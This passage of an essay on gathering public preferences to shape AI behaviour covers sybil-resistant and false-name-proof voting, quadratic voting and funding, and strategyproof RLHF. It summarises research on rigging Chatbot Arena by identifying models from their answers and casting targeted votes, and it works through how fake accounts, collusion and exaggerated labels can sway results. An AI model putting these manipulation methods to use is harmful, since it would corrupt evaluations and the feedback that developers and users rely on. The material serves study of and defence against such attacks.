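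Proof of personhood makes manipulation harder. An operator who wants forty votes has to find forty people willing to lend their accounts, any of whom might reveal the scheme. This is a real obstacle to large-scale fraud, such as the 7.7 million comments that one student submitted to the FCC, but a much smaller one when a group has 20 members and a handful of votes decides the result.

### Voting rules that make extra identities useless

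Organisers who can't stop people from creating extra accounts could look for a voting rule under which those accounts gain nothing. Such a rule is false-name-proof. Majority voting is not, because one more vote can always break a tie. (Extra accounts are worth even more under quadratic voting, where each further vote from the same account costs more.)

In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, Conitzer identified every false-name-proof rule that treats the options alike and never makes anyone worse off for voting. Each of these rules has a fixed probability of picking an option at random, regardless of the votes. Otherwise, it draws two options at random. If all voters prefer the same one, that option wins. If even one voter disagrees, a coin flip decides between the two.

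A vote between two options shows why the result is so bleak. Let $P(a,b)$ be the probability that option A wins with $a$ votes for A and $b$ votes for B. A supporter of A must not gain by casting a second vote, and must not lose by casting one. Once A has at least one vote, further votes for A therefore can't change the probability at all, and the same is true of B. A rule that treats the options alike has to split a 1–1 tie evenly, so

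$$P(a,b)=P(1,1)=\tfrac12\quad\text{for all } a,b\ge 1$$

Wagman and Conitzer (2008) note in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* that when people can freely vote under extra names, the best rule that gives them no reason to do so settles even a 100-to-1 vote with a coin flip. Nobody could use such a rule to gather values from groups that disagree.

The result assumes that extra votes are free. Wagman and Conitzer therefore let everyone vote once for free and suppose that each further vote costs $c$, as a fraction of what winning is worth to the voter. The most responsive false-name-proof rule is then

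$$P(a,b)=\min\{1,\ \tfrac12+c\,(a-b)\}\quad\text{for } a\ge b\ge 1$$

If $c$ is 0.15, an option that leads by 5 votes to 3 wins 80% of the time, and a lead of four votes always wins. When many people vote, the lead is rarely smaller than that, so the rule almost always picks the majority's choice.

This works less well when someone cares a lot about the result. Suppose a company would gain $100,000 from a change to a chatbot's rules and could buy accounts for $70 each. Then $c$ is 0.0007, and an option would need a lead of 715 votes to be sure of winning. Among 1,000 participants, that means about 858 votes to 142.

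Colluders can share the cost of extra votes, which weakens the rule further. To withstand collusion, Wagman and Conitzer have to make the rule much less responsive to votes, so an option leading 5–3 wins only 59% of the time. When $c$ is 0.1 and each option has the support of between one-third and two-thirds of voters, the revised rule would pick the less popular option at least 40% of the time as the number of voters grows.

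Sybil-resilient social choice has a more modest aim. Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, accept that some sybils will get in and try to stop them from changing the status quo. If sybils make up a share $\sigma$ of all voters, a proposal passes only if its share of the vote is greater than

$$\frac12+\frac{\sigma}{2}$$

Suppose a developer's chatbot currently follows *Tell*, and 100 accounts vote on replacing it with *Ask*. Twenty of the accounts are sybils, and all 20 vote for the change. Under simple majority voting, *Ask* needs 51 votes, so it could win with the support of only 31 of the 80 genuine participants. The sybil-resilient rule requires 61 votes, so *Ask* would need the support of 41 genuine participants, a majority of them.

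The drawback is that change becomes harder. If the 20 sybils oppose *Ask* instead, 61 of the 80 genuine participants, or 76%, have to vote for it. Once sybils make up a third of all voters, they can block any change, even one that every genuine participant wants.

Sybils do more damage when genuine voters abstain. *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which two sybils vote for a change, one genuine voter votes against it, and two other genuine voters oppose it but don't vote. The change wins by 2 to 1. The paper's remedy is to add imaginary votes for the status quo. With two of these, the change loses by 3 to 2.

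They also proved how far any such remedy can go. Let $\mu$ be the share of the whole population, sybils included, who are genuine but don't vote. A rule can protect the status quo from sybils and still let genuine voters change it only if

$$3\sigma+2\mu<1$$

With 10% sybils, the condition holds only if fewer than 35% stay away. If the people who stay away have the same mix of opinions as those who vote, the condition relaxes to $3\sigma+\mu<1$, which means sybils must cast less than a third of the votes. The two groups' opinions might be close to matching in a random sample of the public, but organisers of an opt-in sample can't assume this.

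Sybil-resilient voting could suit proposals to amend a written document such as OpenAI's Model Spec, where the existing text is the status quo. It is less suitable for ratings that train a reward model, because they have no obvious status quo. The method also favours whatever the developer wrote first, which disadvantages any minority that the current rule treats badly. Organisers also need to know roughly how many sybils there are. Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon suggest checking a random sample of voters, for instance by looking at their Facebook profiles, but AI can now invent a convincing profile.

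Organisers who analyse groups separately would also need an estimate for each group. Twenty fake members among 1,000 participants are 2% of the total, well within the limit. If all 20 claim to belong to group D, which has 20 true members, they make up half of the group and can block anything the true members want.

### Vote rigging on AI leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks AI models, uses the kind of open voting these theories describe. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Two studies in 2025 measured how many dishonest votes it would take to change the ranking. Both used simulations based on past votes, so neither affected the real leaderboard.

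Someone who wants to rig a leaderboard vote first has to find out which model wrote which answer. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers at Google and several universities, shows that this is easy. Simple software that counted the words in an answer could recognise a chosen model more than 95% of the time. The researchers then simulated an attacker who voted only when the software seemed to have found that model.

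| Change in a model's rank | Dishonest votes | Comparisons the attacker had to request |
|---|---|---|
| From 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| From 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| From 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| From 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker had to request so many comparisons because the chosen model rarely came up. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker can also use comparisons that don't include the chosen model. Chatbot Arena calculates all its scores together from every comparison, so a vote against the model ranked just above the chosen one also helps the chosen one. In a simulation on about 1.7 million past votes, 20,000 new votes raised a model by about four places when the attacker used only comparisons that included it, and by about ten when the attacker used every comparison. Models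 rose by five or six places even when they never appeared in the comparisons.

Without any defences, the main cost of the simpler attack was $440 for training the software that recognised the model. The researchers express the total cost as

$$\left\lceil \frac{N}{m}\right\rceil c_{\text{account}}+N\,c_{\text{action}}+c_{\text{detector}}$$

where $N$ is the number of actions the attacker needs, $m$ the number each account may take, and the three $c$ terms are the costs of an account, an action and the recognition software. Requiring a login raises the cost of an account, and limiting each account's activity means the attacker needs more of them. At 100 comparisons per account, moving a model from fifth to first would take 2,060 accounts. CAPTCHAs add a small cost to every action. Refusing to count repeated prompts adds far more, because the attacker would have to train new software for each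 prompt at about $2.20. For 206,000 comparisons, that comes to roughly $453,000. But this would not stop a company that could recognise its own model's answers by a hidden watermark.

Looking for suspicious voting patterns was less reliable. Min and colleagues found that suspending users who kept casting the same vote cut the gain from one crude strategy by 80%, but an attacker could avoid suspension by voting at random on the other comparisons. A statistical test that compared each user with normal voters detected the random votes but failed against attackers who mostly voted in line with the public ranking. Publishing a slightly altered ranking can expose people who copy it, but it makes the leaderboard less accurate.

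Min and colleagues also tried discarding votes for a model that was unlikely to win based on past results. Even at the strictest setting, their best manipulation strategies gained six or seven places. When developers gather preferences, a similar filter could also discard sincere minority views.

Chatbot Arena already had bot protection and limits on activity, and in early 2025 its operators knew of no attempts to rig the ranking. It was also adding logins, although the researchers caution that people may behave differently without anonymity. The researchers also consider it almost impossible to completely stop a well-funded attacker, who could hire many real people to vote, each of whom could honestly prove they had only one account.

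## Collusion and false accounts in quadratic voting

Organisers can use quadratic voting to give a small group more influence without asking anyone which group they belong to. Each participant gets a budget of credits to spend on the questions they care about. Casting $n$ votes on a question uses $n^2$ credits, so one vote uses 1 credit, two use 4 and ten use 100. Nobody gains by falsely claiming to belong to a group, because group labels don't affect the count. But people can gain a lot from extra accounts and secret agreements, and some proposed fixes reintroduce group labels.

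### Why the price is the square

The inventors of the method expect people to buy votes in proportion to how much they care. Suppose getting their way is worth $u$ credits to a voter, who thinks each vote has a chance $p$ of deciding the result. Then $v$ votes are worth about $puv$ to them and cost $v^2$. They keep buying until one more vote would cost as much as it is worth:

$$2v=pu,\qquad v=\frac{pu}{2}$$

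Someone who cares four times as much therefore buys four times as many votes. Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*, prove that only a quadratic price has this effect. If $v$ votes cost $v^3$ credits, the same person would buy only twice as many votes, and if they cost $v^{1.5}$, the person would buy 16 times as many. If the price were close to one credit per vote, the most determined voter would decide the outcome, and if it rose extremely steeply with each additional vote, everyone would cast a single vote, as in an ordinary election.

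The proof assumes that all voters agree on $p$, that each acts alone, and that nobody has a second account. Lalley and Weyl themselves advise against high-stakes uses in politics until people have run more small-scale experiments.

Some versions of quadratic voting let voters save credits for later decisions. In *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*, Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024) analyse a version they consider more practical, in which everyone gets the same budget for a single election. Votes then show only how much a person cares about one option compared with the others. Someone who cares intensely about ten questions and someone mildly interested in the same ten would both cast about three votes on each.

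In the earlier example with 1,000 participants, suppose the choice between *Tell* and *Ask* is one of many questions and everyone has 100 credits. Outside group D, 560 people prefer *Tell* and 420 prefer *Ask*, but they care more about other questions and spend one credit each on this one. In D, 18 members put all their credits on *Ask*, and the other two spend one credit each on *Tell*. In an ordinary vote, *Tell* would win by 562 to 438. In quadratic voting, 100 credits buy 10 votes, so the 18 members cast 180 votes and *Ask* wins by 600 to 562.

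### The Inclusive.AI experiments

In *Inclusive.AI*, Sharma, Kwon and colleagues tried quadratic voting on a question about AI behaviour. Their 183 participants included people with visual impairments and people from countries such as Bangladesh, India and Pakistan. They saw an image DALL·E had generated for the prompt "A nurse is helping a CEO", and discussed stereotypes with an AI agent and with each other. Then they voted on whether to keep the model as it was, use additional information about the user, track and apply users' preferences, or let users add tags to their requests.

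The researchers randomly assigned participants to quadratic voting or a weighted ranking. In some groups everyone received the same number of voting tokens, and in others a fifth of the participants received 80% of the tokens. In the first round, with 102 people, the option of using additional information received about 15% of a participant's tokens on average under quadratic voting and 25% to 28% under ranking. This difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers allowed for an interaction between the voting method and the distribution of tokens. Tracking preferences received the largest average share, 30% to 34%, in all four set-ups.

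Participants rated quadratic voting about 0.4 points fairer than ranking on a five-point scale, but about 0.2 points lower on participatory democracy and civil liberties. They rated quadratic voting with equal tokens the most democratic overall.

None of the four set-ups included fake accounts or traded votes. Participants signed up by email, and the software gave each of them a blockchain address for voting. An email address is weak evidence that a person has only one account. *Aligning AI with Public Values* (2024), a later study of how AI should analyse political videos, used the same system and describes voting in which organisers know participants by their blockchain addresses, not their real-world identities. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, found only limited work on governing AI models in this way.

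### What extra accounts are worth

One person with 100 credits can buy 10 votes on a question. If they can spread the same credits over four accounts, each account has 25 credits and buys 5 votes, making 20 in total. In general, splitting $w$ credits over $n$ accounts gives

$$n\sqrt{\frac{w}{n}}=\sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{w}$$

votes, or $\sqrt n$ times as many as before. The gain is larger if organisers give every account its own budget, as they would when gathering values from participants.

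| Accounts | Votes from 100 credits split between them | Votes if each account gets 100 credits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 40 |
| 25 | 50 | 250 |
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 |

In the last column, votes rise in proportion to accounts, as in ordinary voting. But an operator who cares about only one question can spend every credit on it, while most real participants spread theirs out. Four fake accounts that put everything on *Tell* would add 40 votes and reverse the result in the example, to 602 against 600. In an ordinary vote, overcoming a deficit of 38 would take 39 fake accounts.

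The middle column applies where people can buy or transfer credits, as in many decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), online organisations whose members vote with tokens recorded on a blockchain. Some designers have hoped that fees would make splitting unprofitable. Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Concave is the New Linear*, prove that ordinary fees per account cannot do this. If each account costs $c$ tokens, an attacker with $a$ tokens and $n$ accounts gets

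$$n\sqrt{\frac{a}{n}-c}=\sqrt{na-cn^2}$$

votes. The best choice is $n=a/2c$, which gives $a/(2\sqrt c)$ votes. With a fee of 4 tokens, 100 tokens buy about 25 votes and 1,000 buy 250, whereas an honest voter with one account would get 10 and about 32. A higher fee lowers the attacker's total, but it still grows in proportion to their money. Organisers could charge more for each further account a person opens, but they would first have to know which accounts belonged to the same person.

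Bennett and colleagues then recalculated 50 past votes in five DAOs as if they had used quadratic voting. To match the voting power of everyone who took part in an average Uniswap vote, an attacker would have needed tokens worth $302.6 million under the usual rule of one vote per token. Under quadratic voting, tokens worth about $75,000 would have been enough if the attacker split them between accounts. These figures are for the worst case, in which honest voters each keep their tokens in one account and don't respond to the attack.

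Bennett and colleagues warn that proof of personhood prevents this only if buying verified accounts costs more than winning is worth. They suggest combining quadratic voting with a second condition, such as approval from a minimum number of verified people. This would block one person acting alone, but not real people who work together.

### Trading votes

Suppose two people with 100 credits each care about different questions. If each spends everything on their own question, both questions get 10 votes. If they agree to spend 50 credits on each other's question as well as their own, each question gets

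$$\sqrt{50}+\sqrt{50}\approx 14.1$$

votes. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding*, prove that this equal split is best for both, and that each gains a factor of $\sqrt2$. Ten people with ten different questions could raise each from 10 votes to nearly 32 in the same way. A ring of $k$ people thus gains as much on each question as one person who splits a budget over $k$ accounts.

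Either partner can cheat by promising 50 credits to the other's question but secretly putting all 100 on their own. Their question then gets about 17 votes, and the other person's gets 7. A secret ballot helps deter collusion because partners can't check on each other. Friends may keep their promises anyway, and a group that votes together many times can punish cheats later.

Georgescu and colleagues call collusion the most concerning disadvantage of quadratic voting. They cite Weyl's finding that a group saves the most credits when every member casts the group's average number of votes. If one person wants to cast 10 votes and another none, they can cast 5 each and spend 50 credits in total instead of 100. Georgescu and colleagues object that the second person would not spend 25 credits for nothing, so they count collusion as beneficial only if at least one member gains and none loses.

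A bribe could make up for that loss, and a person's first votes on a question take few credits. One person would need 10,000 credits to cast 100 votes on a question, whereas 100 people could cast one vote each for 100 credits in total and keep almost all of their budgets. *DAO Decentralization* (2023) shows that quadratic voting can therefore make bribery cheaper, depending on whether people demand the same bribe as they would under other rules. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that a black market in votes is hard to suppress.

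### Quadratic funding

Designers have developed most of their repairs for quadratic funding, a related way to divide a sponsor's money between projects that benefit many people, such as open-source software. People tend to give too little to such projects because they can enjoy the results without paying. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl, in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, propose that if person $i$ gives $c_i$, the project should receive

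$$F=\Big(\sum_i\sqrt{c_i}\Big)^2=\sum_i c_i+\sum_{i\ne j}\sqrt{c_i c_j}$$

The first sum on the right is the total donated, and the second is the sponsor's subsidy, which counts each pair of donors twice. One donor who gives $100 attracts no subsidy. Four donors who give $25 each attract $300, and 100 who give $1 each attract $9,900.

Two people are enough to exploit this. In Buterin's *Pairwise coordination subsidies*, both put a large sum $W$ into a fake project that pays the money back to them. The project receives

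$$(2\sqrt W)^2=4W$$

so they recover their $2W$ and gain another $2W$. If they put in a million dollars each, they make two million between them, and there is no limit to how much they can extract. If the sponsor has a fixed pot and scales all subsidies down to fit, the two take nearly all of it as $W$ grows.

Buterin and colleagues recognised the danger of collusion in their original proposal. In one of their examples, 100 colluders give $1,000 each, and the sponsor pays out only a tenth of what the formula prescribes. The colluders' project still gets $1 million, a profit of $9,000 each. But a member who secretly gives nothing saves $1,000 and loses only $199 of their share. Such a group may therefore break up, but one person who controls 100 accounts has no partners who could cheat.

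The repairs also apply to quadratic voting, because the number of votes is the square root of $F$ when $F$ is calculated from credits instead of money. Organisers can calculate a repaired $F$ and take its square root.

### Three repairs

*Pairwise discounting*, which Buterin proposes in the same post, reduces the subsidy for pairs who often support the same projects. It multiplies each pair's part of the subsidy by

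$$k_{ij}=\frac{M}{M+\sum_p\sqrt{c_{ip}\,c_{jp}}}$$

where $c_{ip}$ is what person $i$ gave to project $p$, and organisers choose $M$. A smaller $M$ means a heavier discount. The two colluders now gain

$$\frac{2MW}{M+W}<2M$$

If $M$ is $100, two colluders get less than $200 however much they put in. The limit for $n$ colluders is $n(n-1)M$, so it rises to $9,000 for ten accounts and $990,000 for a hundred. The repair stops a few accounts from extracting unlimited money, but it still rewards people for opening more accounts.

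*Cluster matching* sorts people into groups, adds up what each group gave, and treats each total as if it came from one donor:

$$F=\Big(\sum_g\sqrt{\sum_{i\in g}\frac{c_i}{t_i}}\Big)^2$$

Here $t_i$ is the number of groups person $i$ belongs to, and the person's contribution is divided equally among those groups. A hundred accounts in a single group now attract no subsidy on their own. However, one person who belongs to four groups and gives $100 counts as four donors of $25, so the project receives $400. In voting, the same person would turn 100 credits into 20 votes, as if they had split the credits over four accounts. If organisers accept people's own statements about their groups, falsely claiming to belong to a group works as well as creating a false account.

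In *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding*, Miller, Weyl and Erichsen (2023) found that neither pairwise discounting nor cluster matching meets their definition of collusion resistance. The definition requires that the subsidy grow no faster than the square root of each of three quantities: the amount one person gives, the amount a group gives, and the number of people who join a group. Pairwise discounting fails the third requirement, and cluster matching fails the first two.

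They therefore combined the two ideas in *connection-oriented cluster matching*, which meets all three requirements if organisers know the groups. It works like cluster matching, but discounts contributions from people who have ties to both groups in a pair:

$$F=\sum_i c_i+\sum_{g\ne h}\sqrt{\sum_{i\in g}\frac{c_i^{1/k_{ih}}}{t_i}\cdot\sum_{j\in h}\frac{c_j^{1/k_{jg}}}{t_j}}$$

The exponent depends on $k_{ih}$, which is 2 if person $i$ shares any group with a member of $h$, and 1 otherwise. A $100 contribution from someone with ties to the other group therefore counts as $10. The person with four groups now gets $130 for the project instead of $400.

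### Results from Gitcoin

Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform, used quadratic funding from 2018 and introduced a connection-oriented method in late 2023. Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025), in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, report that the method's first version, which used the formula above, did not work well. Donors' groups overlapped so much that the formula discounted nearly every contribution. Projects ended up with very similar amounts, and people at Gitcoin could not see how the formula favoured the good ones.

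The second version gives up the mathematical guarantees. For each pair of groups, it ignores anyone who belongs to both, and calculates

$$\text{subsidy}=\sum_{g,h}\sqrt{\sum_{i\in g\setminus h}w_{ig}c_i\cdot\sum_{j\in h\setminus g}w_{jh}c_j}$$

where $g\setminus h$ means the people in $g$ but not in $h$, and $w_{ig}$ is the share of person $i$'s membership that belongs to $g$. The person with four groups attracts no subsidy at all. But if Buterin's two colluders can get themselves placed in two separate groups, they again gain $2W$ without limit.

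Gitcoin had trouble finding suitable groups. It first looked at public blockchain records of which events people had attended and which organisations they had joined, but only about 20% of donors had such records. It then grouped donors who had supported exactly the same set of projects, but colluders could avoid being grouped together by each giving a small amount to a different set of other projects. Finally, Gitcoin treated each project's donors as a group.

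Of the 38 funding rounds since the change, 32 used the new method or a blend of old and new, and distributed about $4 million. Miller, Weyl and Kanich interviewed eight volunteers who managed rounds. Six said the old method favoured the most popular projects, and all eight thought the new one distributed money better. Half worried that the new method gave people less reason to take part. In simulations with 25 donors in five groups, the new method came closer than the old one to the best possible result for everyone.

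This is good evidence that the people running the rounds liked the method, but weak evidence that it stops fraud. Gitcoin used other tools against fake accounts, and the researchers did not measure how much fraud either formula prevented. The simulated donors cared about each other but did not cheat. One author worked part-time for Gitcoin during parts of the project.

### When a real community looks like a ring

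The table applies the repairs to the choice between *Tell* and *Ask*. It assumes that D's members vote alike because they share a religion, not because they have agreed to. Group A splits 420 to 280 in favour of *Tell*, while B and C are evenly divided. The last column adds four fake accounts that each spend 100 credits on *Tell*.

| Counting method | Votes for *Ask* | Votes for *Tell* | Votes for *Tell* with four fakes |
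|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic voting | 600 | 562 | 602 |
| Pairwise discount, $M=100$ | 574 | 559 | 595 |
| Pairwise discount, $M=10$ | 490 | 536 | 557 |
| Cluster matching, only D treated as a group | 462 | 561 | 601 |
| Cluster matching, all four groups | 75 | 38 | 46 if the fakes join A, 78 if each forms a new group |

With the heavier pairwise discount, D loses a vote it would otherwise have won, even though nobody has cheated. The discount depends on how many credits two people put on the same option, so it hardly affects people who spend one credit each but sharply reduces the votes of 18 people who spend 100 each. One person with 18 fake accounts could cast the same votes, so organisers who look only at the votes cannot tell that person from a devout community.

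The lighter discount does not protect D from the fake accounts either. They win by 21 votes instead of two, because the discount removes more votes from D and its allies than from the four fake accounts, which form few pairs to discount.

Cluster matching can hurt or help D, depending on which voters the organisers treat as groups. If they treat only D as a group, perhaps because its members all know each other, its 180 votes for *Ask* shrink to 42 while everyone else's count in full. If they treat the other three as groups too, the large groups' votes shrink even more, and D's side wins by a wide margin. Connection-oriented matching gives the same result here because nobody belongs to two groups.

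But pooling every group again rewards people for posing as members of a small one. A member of A who spends 100 credits on *Tell* adds about two votes in A, but would add nearly nine by claiming to belong to D. An operator of fake accounts can gain even more by inventing groups. Four fake accounts in group A would not change the result, but if each claimed a different new religion, they would add 10 votes each and win. A fixed list of religions would prevent this, but would also force real people into categories that may not fit them.

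Honest donors at Gitcoin had a similar problem. One of the eight managers whom Miller, Weyl and Kanich interviewed said that donors who independently reached the same conclusion about projects, after watching them deliver over several rounds, "start getting penalized".

### Should agreement across differences count for more?

Supporters of these methods do not consider this a flaw. Miller, Weyl and Erichsen argue that "good" natural coordination and "bad" planned coordination are mathematically the same. Quadratic funding gives too much to any group whose members care about each other, because its formula assumes that everyone gives only for their own benefit. If 50 people donate to a project for the sake of one friend, the sponsor pays as if 51 people needed it. Miller, Weyl and Erichsen therefore want more money to go to projects that a diverse group supports.

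A reader of Buterin's post objected that pairwise discounting would penalise people who consistently support climate projects. Buterin conceded that it gives less weight to genuinely strong preferences, but he argued that penalising "tribes" is a benefit because close-knit groups already have ways to cooperate, such as social pressure or taxes, and so need the subsidy less. They can still receive a subsidy, but a smaller one than the same number of unconnected people would.

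This is a good argument about money, but it is much weaker for AI values. A congregation that wants a new roof can collect for it, so a sponsor may reasonably prefer a project that would not happen otherwise. But twenty people can't change the rules of a chatbot that millions use, however well they cooperate, unless the developer listens to them.

The value of broad support also depends on whom a rule affects. If a rule, such as one on how long a chatbot's answers should be, affects everyone in much the same way, support from very different people is a good reason to adopt it. Jokes about D's religion affect D's members far more than anyone else, and outsiders may have no strong view. Requiring D to find allies would give most weight to the people with the least at stake. Group-aware consensus avoids part of this problem, because a small group that votes together can block a statement even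 if it has no allies.

Buterin's *Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell* (2024) cites Weyl's definition of pluralism, which values both the flourishing of different social groups and cooperation between them. A discount on similar votes promotes cooperation but may disadvantage a group that wants to preserve its way of life. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* suggests that different communities could instead govern their own versions of a model. D could then set its own rule on jokes without outvoting anyone, but it couldn't change what the chatbot tells other people. Someone would also still have to decide who belongs to D.

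Rewarding diverse support also gives people a reason to fake diversity. Another reader of Buterin's post pointed out that two colluders could each persuade strangers to back a different fake project and never appear as a pair. An operator with AI agents could give each account a different religion and voting history. Miller, Weyl and Kanich note that groups can sometimes come from reliable records, such as a company's list of departments. When people name their own groups, how to encourage them to do so truthfully is still an open question. Miller's *A Case Study in Plural Governance Design* nevertheless proposes the connection-oriented approach for decisions about AI alignment.

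## Aggregation rules that limit what dishonest answers can do

Even a real person who has one account and colludes with no one can change a result by exaggerating. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example in which three people rate a chatbot's response from 0 to 10. Two give it a 6. The third thinks it deserves a 3, and an honest rating would make the average 5. If the third person reports 0 instead, the average falls to 4, which is closer to the 3 they want. The median, or middle rating, is 6 either way.

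A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. The median is strategyproof as long as each person has one ideal value and wants the result to be as close to it as possible. Someone whose ideal is below the median can move the median only by reporting a value above it, which pushes the result further from their ideal.

Few rules ensure that nobody ever gains from a false answer. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, covers votes in which people may rank the options in any order and at least three options can win. A rule that doesn't involve chance can then prevent all gains from false rankings only by letting one fixed person decide. The theorem doesn't apply to majority voting between two options, or to the median if some rankings never occur, such as a person whose ideal rating is 3 preferring 9 to 5. Chatbot responses rarely line up on a single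 scale like this.

A vote is harder to manipulate if voters don't know how others will vote or which rule the organisers will use. But Conitzer and colleagues warn that organisers often can't guarantee that voters lack this information.

Ordinary RLHF is open to this kind of manipulation. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) notes that it works like a Borda count, even when its designers didn't mean to choose a voting rule. In a Borda count, an option earns a point for every option that a voter ranks below it. Suppose three people rank four responses. Two rank them W, X, Y, Z, and the third ranks them X, W, Y, Z. W wins by 8 points to 7. If the third person dishonestly ranks W last, W drops to 6 points and X wins, although two of the three people prefer W.

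### What one dishonest labeller can do

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for methods meant to respect diverse preferences. In its model, each response has a numerical score for each of its features, such as how direct or cautious it is. Each labeller (a person who compares responses) gives each feature a weight, and the weighted sum of the scores is the response's value to that labeller. A dishonest labeller answers as if they had different weights.

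Labellers can exaggerate their preferences even though they only choose between pairs of responses. Developers usually assume that someone with a weak preference will sometimes pick the response they like less, so a labeller who never does appears to have a strong preference.

The paper proves that max-min training, which protects whoever is worst off, rewards such lies. In its example, a model must choose between two responses that differ in two features, which can be called directness and caution. Response A has 0.5 units of each, while response B has 0.75 units of directness and no caution. Labeller 1 cares only about directness, and labeller 2 gives both features a weight of one half.

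| | Value to labeller 1 | Value to labeller 2 | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, if both are honest | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, if both are honest | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| A, if labeller 1 pretends to dislike caution | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B, if labeller 1 pretends to dislike caution | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

If both labellers are honest, max-min picks A. If labeller 1 pretends to dislike caution as much as they like directness, A appears worthless to them, so max-min picks B. Labeller 1's true benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while labeller 2's falls from 0.5 to 0.375. A similar lie also works against a method that adds up the labellers' values.

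With that second method, one dishonest labeller can ruin the outcome, however many labellers there are. Suppose everyone except labeller 1 wants accuracy, and response A is very accurate. Response B isn't accurate at all, but it has a trace of something labeller 1 likes and a large amount of a feature nobody cares about, such as a particular layout. If labeller 1 pretends to care enormously about layout, the method picks B. Labeller 1 gains almost nothing from this, while everyone else loses nearly all the benefit they could have had.

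This example depends on one labeller claiming a preference as strong as everyone else's combined. The developer could reduce the damage by capping the strength of preference that the method can attribute to each person, but this would also reduce the influence of people who really care that much.

Complete strategyproofness can also reduce the total benefit to labellers. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ labellers, any strategyproof method may achieve as little as $1/k$ of the best possible total. Suppose ten labellers each have a different favourite response, worth 1 to them, and all like an eleventh response almost as much. Each values the remaining responses at practically nothing. Choosing the eleventh would give a total of nearly 10. But a method that chose such compromises would give each labeller a reason to claim they hated the eleventh response, in the hope of getting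 their favourite.

Every strategyproof method, even one that uses chance, is a mixture of rules that follow a single labeller and rules that choose between two responses fixed in advance. In the worst case, such a method selects one labeller's favourite response, for a total of about 1. With 1,000 labellers, it guarantees only a thousandth of the best total.

### When honesty costs less

The worst case assumes that people may have any preferences at all. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that a response's value is a weighted sum of its features, as Kleine Buening and colleagues do in their main model. It shows that a developer can then safely hold a separate vote on each question the model might face. The vote counts only which response each person prefers, so nobody gains by exaggerating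 how much they care.

One such rule is random dictatorship, in which the developer draws a participant at random for each question and the model answers as that person would. If 70% of participants prefer a response, the model gives it 70% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single trained model can give every participant the same benefit as this lottery, or come as close to it as the developer likes.

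Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that ordinary RLHF approaches a rule of this kind when labellers always choose the response they prefer and the training questions resemble those the model will later face. This is consistent with the Borda example because the models use what they have learned differently. If a model always gives the top-scoring response, even a small lead decides which response it gives, so lying to create that lead is worthwhile. The model Wojtowicz and colleagues describe instead gives responses in proportion to how often people choose them.

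Random dictatorship can still treat minorities badly. If a few people care intensely about something and a large majority mildly disagrees, the majority's view usually prevails, and there is no limit to how large the total loss can be. In the earlier example, group D makes up 2% of participants, so a random draw would favour their view on jokes about their religion far too rarely, given how much they care.

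Wojtowicz and colleagues found only limited losses in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, AI responses and trolley problems. But some of the 2,387 people in the AI data would have been better off with a model that picked responses by coin flip. A strategyproof rule gives people no reason to lie about their preferences, but it may not be false-name-proof, meaning that someone could still gain by using several identities. For example, an operator with 40 accounts would get 40 chances in the draw.

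All these rules apply to the people who answer, not to those who run the collection. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) finds that whoever assigns items to participants can steer a model even if every answer is honest.

### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that keeps most of the median's protection without giving up as much benefit. It has four steps:

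1. For each labeller separately, estimate the feature weights that best explain their comparisons.
2. Draw a region around each estimate that very probably contains the weights behind the labeller's answers. The more comparisons they make, the smaller the region.
3. Take the median weight for each feature across all labellers. Since the weights are uncertain, repeat this for every combination of weights in the regions, which gives a set of possible medians.
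4. For each way the model could behave, calculate the benefit under the least favourable medians in the set. Train the model to behave in the way that does best on this pessimistic measure.

If the developer knew the reported weights exactly, nobody could gain by lying. The proof assumes that the model can adjust each feature without affecting the others. The model then increases a feature as far as possible if the median weight is positive and reduces it as far as possible if the median is negative. This amounts to a majority vote on each feature, so a labeller who wants more caution cannot get a better result by misreporting that preference.

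In practice the developer has to estimate the weights, and an error can turn a small positive median into a negative one. This leaves some room for manipulation. Apart from constants and logarithms, the most a labeller can gain by lying is

$$\kappa\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of comparisons each labeller makes. The factor $\kappa$ is small if the labeller's comparisons cover all the ways the model might behave. Four times as many comparisons would halve the possible gain.

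The method also comes close to the best average benefit when there are many labellers and each makes a great many comparisons. With $k$ labellers, the shortfall is at most roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}+\kappa^{*}k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $\kappa^{*}$ measures how well the comparisons cover the best behaviour. The second term is demanding. If the number of labellers doubles, each of them has to make four times as many comparisons to keep it the same.

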